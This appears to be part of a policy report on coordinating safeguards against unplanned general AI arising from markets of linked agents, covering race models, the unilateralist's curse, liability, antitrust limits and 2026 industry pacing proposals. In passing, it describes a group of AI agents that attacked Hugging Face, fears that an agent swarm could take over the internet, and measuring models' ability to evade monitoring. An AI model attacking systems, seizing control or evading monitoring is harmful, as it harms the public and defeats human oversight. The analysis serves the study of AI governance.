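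The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work very closely with one government, which would make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize control. Rules could require openness or limit what the project may do, but a powerful enough project could ignore them. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though they warn against confidence in either direction.

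Another Forethought researcher, William MacAskill, is more favourable to a project shared among governments, tentatively finding it feasible and desirable. His note appears in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a series described as work in progress. His conclusion conflicts less with Hadshar and Davidson's than it appears to, because he considers an ideal version of an international project, whereas they ask what would happen if Western development were centralised, whether done well or badly.

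Neither arrangement would rule out unintended general AI. Several competing laboratories would keep selling models to companies that connect them. A single project could prevent this by keeping its models to itself, but that would concentrate power in the way Hadshar and Davidson fear. To spread the benefits, they suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. That would recreate the market of agents, all built on the same project's models and likely to share their faults.

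## Which actors would have to coordinate, and what stands in the way

Adopting a safeguard in a market of agents would require at least nine kinds of actor to coordinate, because each holds only part of the necessary knowledge and power. A laboratory that uses its models only internally can make the same decision alone.

| Actor | What it alone sees or controls | What it would have to agree to |
|---|---|---|
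| Frontier laboratories | How they trained their models, and who gets access | Test groups of agents, and tell others about faults |
| Firms that combine models into products | Which tools an orchestrator can reach, and which jobs it accepts | Test the combination and keep a way to stop it |
| Protocol stewards | What a message between agents must contain | Make the owner's identity and the history of a job compulsory |
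| Cloud providers | How much computing each customer uses, and the power to cut it off | Look for linked clusters across customers, and obey a lawful order to halt them |
| Publishers of open weights | The decision to publish, which they can't reverse | Test first, and hold back models that fail |
| Insurers | Claims from many firms, which may reveal a shared fault | Pool their data, and refuse cover to agents without basic controls |
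| National regulators | Legal power to demand records and impose penalties | Accept common rules, so that no country becomes a refuge for unsafe agents |
| Public testing institutes | Models from several competing developers | Test networks, using the same methods |
| The US and Chinese governments | Their own intelligence, and authority over most of the leading developers | Warn each other of incidents, and accept limits that both can verify |

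Suppose the network that settles storm claims gradually begins to complete jobs nobody designed it for. The insurance company notices that its orchestrator handles odder requests than before. The lab that supplies the orchestrator's model sees a good customer using it more. The cloud provider sees heavier traffic, but if the garage's agent runs on another company's cloud, each provider sees only one end of the exchange. All of this looks like good business to the companies involved, so none has a reason to contact a regulator.

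A single project needs fewer agreements. The laboratory knows what it is training, and perhaps only its government and an outside tester also have to act. If each of the three has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a safeguard, all three agree 51% of the time (0.8³). All nine actors in the table would agree only 13% of the time (0.8⁹), and most rows stand for many organisations. These estimates are too low in one respect, because actors influence each other. Once the large cloud providers require a safeguard, the firms that rent from them have little choice but to adopt it. But the estimate for nine actors is too high if some of them don't know that a safeguard is needed.

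Insurers may be the best placed to notice a fault that many customers share, because it would show up in their losses. Tomašev and colleagues hope that insurers will charge more to cover riskier agents and refuse to cover those without proper controls, which would keep those agents out of the market. They also mention "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to certify that firms meet public safety goals. Auditors might compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers at least pay for their own mistakes, but they base premiums on past losses, and there are none from general AI.

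### Trading safety for speed

Actors who know they should coordinate may still have reasons not to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

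A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

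s = µ / (en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first AI. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level s equal to µ/(ne), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, µ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, and e is the enmity between teams. At s = 1, a team takes every precaution. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are completely safe, whereas five teams choose s = 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. A team with four rivals will probably not win, so it sacrifices less by being careless.

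Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

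Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities can also increase it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows (s = lead/e, where s is safety and e is enmity), because if it were more careful, the second team would be tempted to cut corners and overtake it. A leader that sees a rival close behind therefore drops most of its precautions.

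Both patterns have exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, although complete ignorance is still safest. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

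In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information that tells rivals where they stand is probably harmful, which makes it awkward to verify any agreement to slow down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions but leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The model implies that removing it was prudent, but outsiders were left unable to check the conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of the trust needed for an agreement, and an agreement could let teams escape the race altogether. Information about rivals' progress may therefore be worth publishing if it supports a limit that everyone keeps.

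The model's main assumption, that developers know they are in a race, fails on the unplanned path. Forty suppliers of office software don't care which of them builds the first general AI, so the enmity between them, e, is zero, and in the model they would all take every precaution. Real suppliers wouldn't, because precautions would lose them money and customers, whereas in the model precautions only slow a developer down. The model also makes the risk depend on the level of safety, s, that the winner chooses, but in a network that nobody designed, no one sets that level for the whole.

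The apparent benefit of ignorance doesn't apply to suppliers of narrow systems either. Teams in the model may not know how capable they are, but they know they are building something dangerous. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were roughly in that position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A supplier who has never thought about general AI has no reason to race, but also no reason to take precautions against it.

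### When one actor can go ahead alone

Coordination can fail even among people who all want the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. If each follows their own judgement, the step happens more often than it should, because one person who overestimates its value is enough to make it happen.

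Suppose that ten developers have similar models, and that publishing the weights of any of them would be a mistake. Each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With fifty developers it is 92%. Developers who read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but the most optimistic developer still decides for everyone.

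Requiring at least two of the ten to judge publication safe before anyone goes ahead would reduce the risk from 40% to about 9%. But rules like this can also prevent good decisions. If any one of the ten could veto a harmless model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the model would stay unpublished 40% of the time.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect people who allow for their own fallibility, though it is often treated as a flaw in collective action itself. A developer about to publish who sees that nine others have held back should consider whether they know something it doesn't. This is sound advice for developers of open-weight models, who can see what their competitors have released.

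It works only if the others have considered the same step, though. A firm that connects a legal database to its agents can't know that it is adding the last skill the network lacked. If no other firm has made that connection, the most likely reason is that none needed it. And the 5% is the chance of getting a decision wrong, but on the unplanned path every connection may be sensible for the firm that makes it, so ten cautious firms that consulted each other about each connection might approve them all.

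### Many hands

After a harm, it may be impossible to find anyone clearly to blame. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 work on public officials. So many officials contribute to a decision that none seems responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same difficulty with large groups of AI agents, and point out that linking outcomes to earlier actions is hard even with a single agent.

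Dividing liability among firms weakens each firm's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose ten firms' agents settle claims together, with a 20% chance each year of an error that costs £1 million. Any one firm could prevent the error with a check that costs £50,000 a year. The expected loss is £200,000 a year, so a firm that bore all of it would pay for the check. But if a court would divide the damages equally, each firm expects to lose only £20,000 a year, so none of them pays. One insurer that covered all ten firms would have a reason to insist on the check, but ten separate insurers would have no more reason to do so than the firms.

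Company law holds a firm liable for what its employees do together, so nobody has to trace the fault to one of them. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a precedent and suggest creating something similar for groups of agents. It should work for a group that has a stable membership and some money of its own. But a company is registered by its founders, and an unplanned network would have no one to register it. A legislature could instead make one participant liable for what the others do, such as the firm that accepted the customer's request. That firm would have a reason to choose its partners carefully.

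### Agreements that competition law may forbid

Competition (antitrust) law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In September 2026, the heads of four AI companies publicly supported a slower pace. Nine days later, news broke of a lawsuit alleging that the slowdown was an illegal agreement. The suit claims that the companies' coordination may have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

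Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration objects that the exemption would protect the companies from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse, but they also propose a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

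In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists from across the political spectrum whether an agreement to slow AI for safety's sake should get special protection. Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). For example, the Department of Justice can issue a "business review letter", which tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

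Another paper identifies antitrust law as a deeper obstacle. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. If courts apply this reasoning to AI, they may strike down an agreement to slow development even if its purpose is safety.

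Many other forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. For instance, companies that share a way to test for a fault can still compete to sell better models.

Safeguards for a network of agents could raise problems under competition law. If the main suppliers refused to connect any agent without a certificate, a small competitor might call it a boycott, and if they agreed on a common charge for each message, it might look like price-fixing. One of the Chamber's respondents thought that a standards organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. That arrangement would suit the organisations that maintain agent protocols.

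### What coordination exists

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of the current arrangements among companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum focuses on the most advanced models. A member could use it to warn the others about a group of agents, but most firms that link agents don't belong to it.

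In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union started a network of public testing institutes. It has no Chinese member. The members develop and try out common testing methods together, and in 2025 they tested AI agents for problems such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This comes closer to testing linked systems than the forum's work does, but examining agents individually would not reveal what many agents can do together in a market.

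In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They argued that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, the situation Armstrong and colleagues had modelled.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

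His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

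Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for the essay within nine hours. But supporting an essay is much easier than delaying a model. Hassabis added that the details needed work, and Berkowitz doubted that the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

Embedded evaluators could help with groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, since those agents belonged to one company and left records there. But the evaluators would see little of what customers build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report three measures, all of which describe the inside of a lab: how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

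The companies then considered where a common limit might lie. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on pretraining loss that would hold until developers could better understand and monitor AI. He also published OpenAI's own record of loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. In December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own record and his doubts about using loss as a limit.

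凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. He would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

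Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If such a model gave every word containing a Z a probability of one in a billion, each of those words would add about 30 bits to its total loss. If one word in 200 contains a Z, the average loss would rise by 0.15 bits per word, but the model would be almost as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues still consider the limit worthwhile, but weaker than other proposals.

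Two of Kaplan's measures, general ability and the ability to evade monitoring, could in principle be applied to a network of agents, though a limit on loss, another of the measures, would not restrain one. Someone outside the laboratories would have to do the measuring.

The governments of the United States and China now have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They had already made a written commitment in November 2024, when both governments' accounts of a meeting between their presidents said that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers only one use of AI and applies regardless of how general the system is. An incident channel could be more useful for linked systems, because a government can report an incident without knowing which model or company caused it. But the government would first have to recognise the incident,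 which even OpenAI was slow to do with its own agents.

### Whether broad coordination is worth seeking

Many people think coordination on this scale is hopeless. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spent the day Amodei's essay came out promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their proposal would otherwise look like an attempt to capture the regulators. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers around the world were struggling to agree in the days after the essay.

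James Manyika of Google draws the opposite conclusion from the technology's global reach. He told Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, that he didn't know how to think about safety country by country. But the DeepMind Institute, which he helps lead, is a forum for debate and binds nobody.

Others think broad coordination would be harmful even if it were possible. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people invoke the curse to stop others from acting, and that acting without general consent mostly does good. If all nine kinds of organisation in the table had to approve every new connection between agents, the largest companies could block smaller competitors, and hospitals might wait years for useful tools.

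This is a strong objection to giving everyone a veto, but most items in the table don't require one. Neither a compulsory field for an agent's owner nor a shared format for reporting incidents delays anyone's product. They also don't depend on trust between Washington and Beijing, because a Chinese supplier that wanted American customers would have to use the protocol those customers use. Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether agents should trade freely across borders or stay within national markets. Free trade would need more common rules, while national markets would let each government enforce its own rules at its border.

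Not everyone has to agree at once. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than half of the world's rented cloud computing, so they could make agent registration nearly universal. But registration would miss agents that run on private machines with open weights, and it would give the three companies power over everyone else's agents. Slowing frontier research is much harder to arrange, because it imposes large costs on companies that may not trust each other. It would also do less about the unplanned route to general AI, because companies could keep connecting the models they already have.
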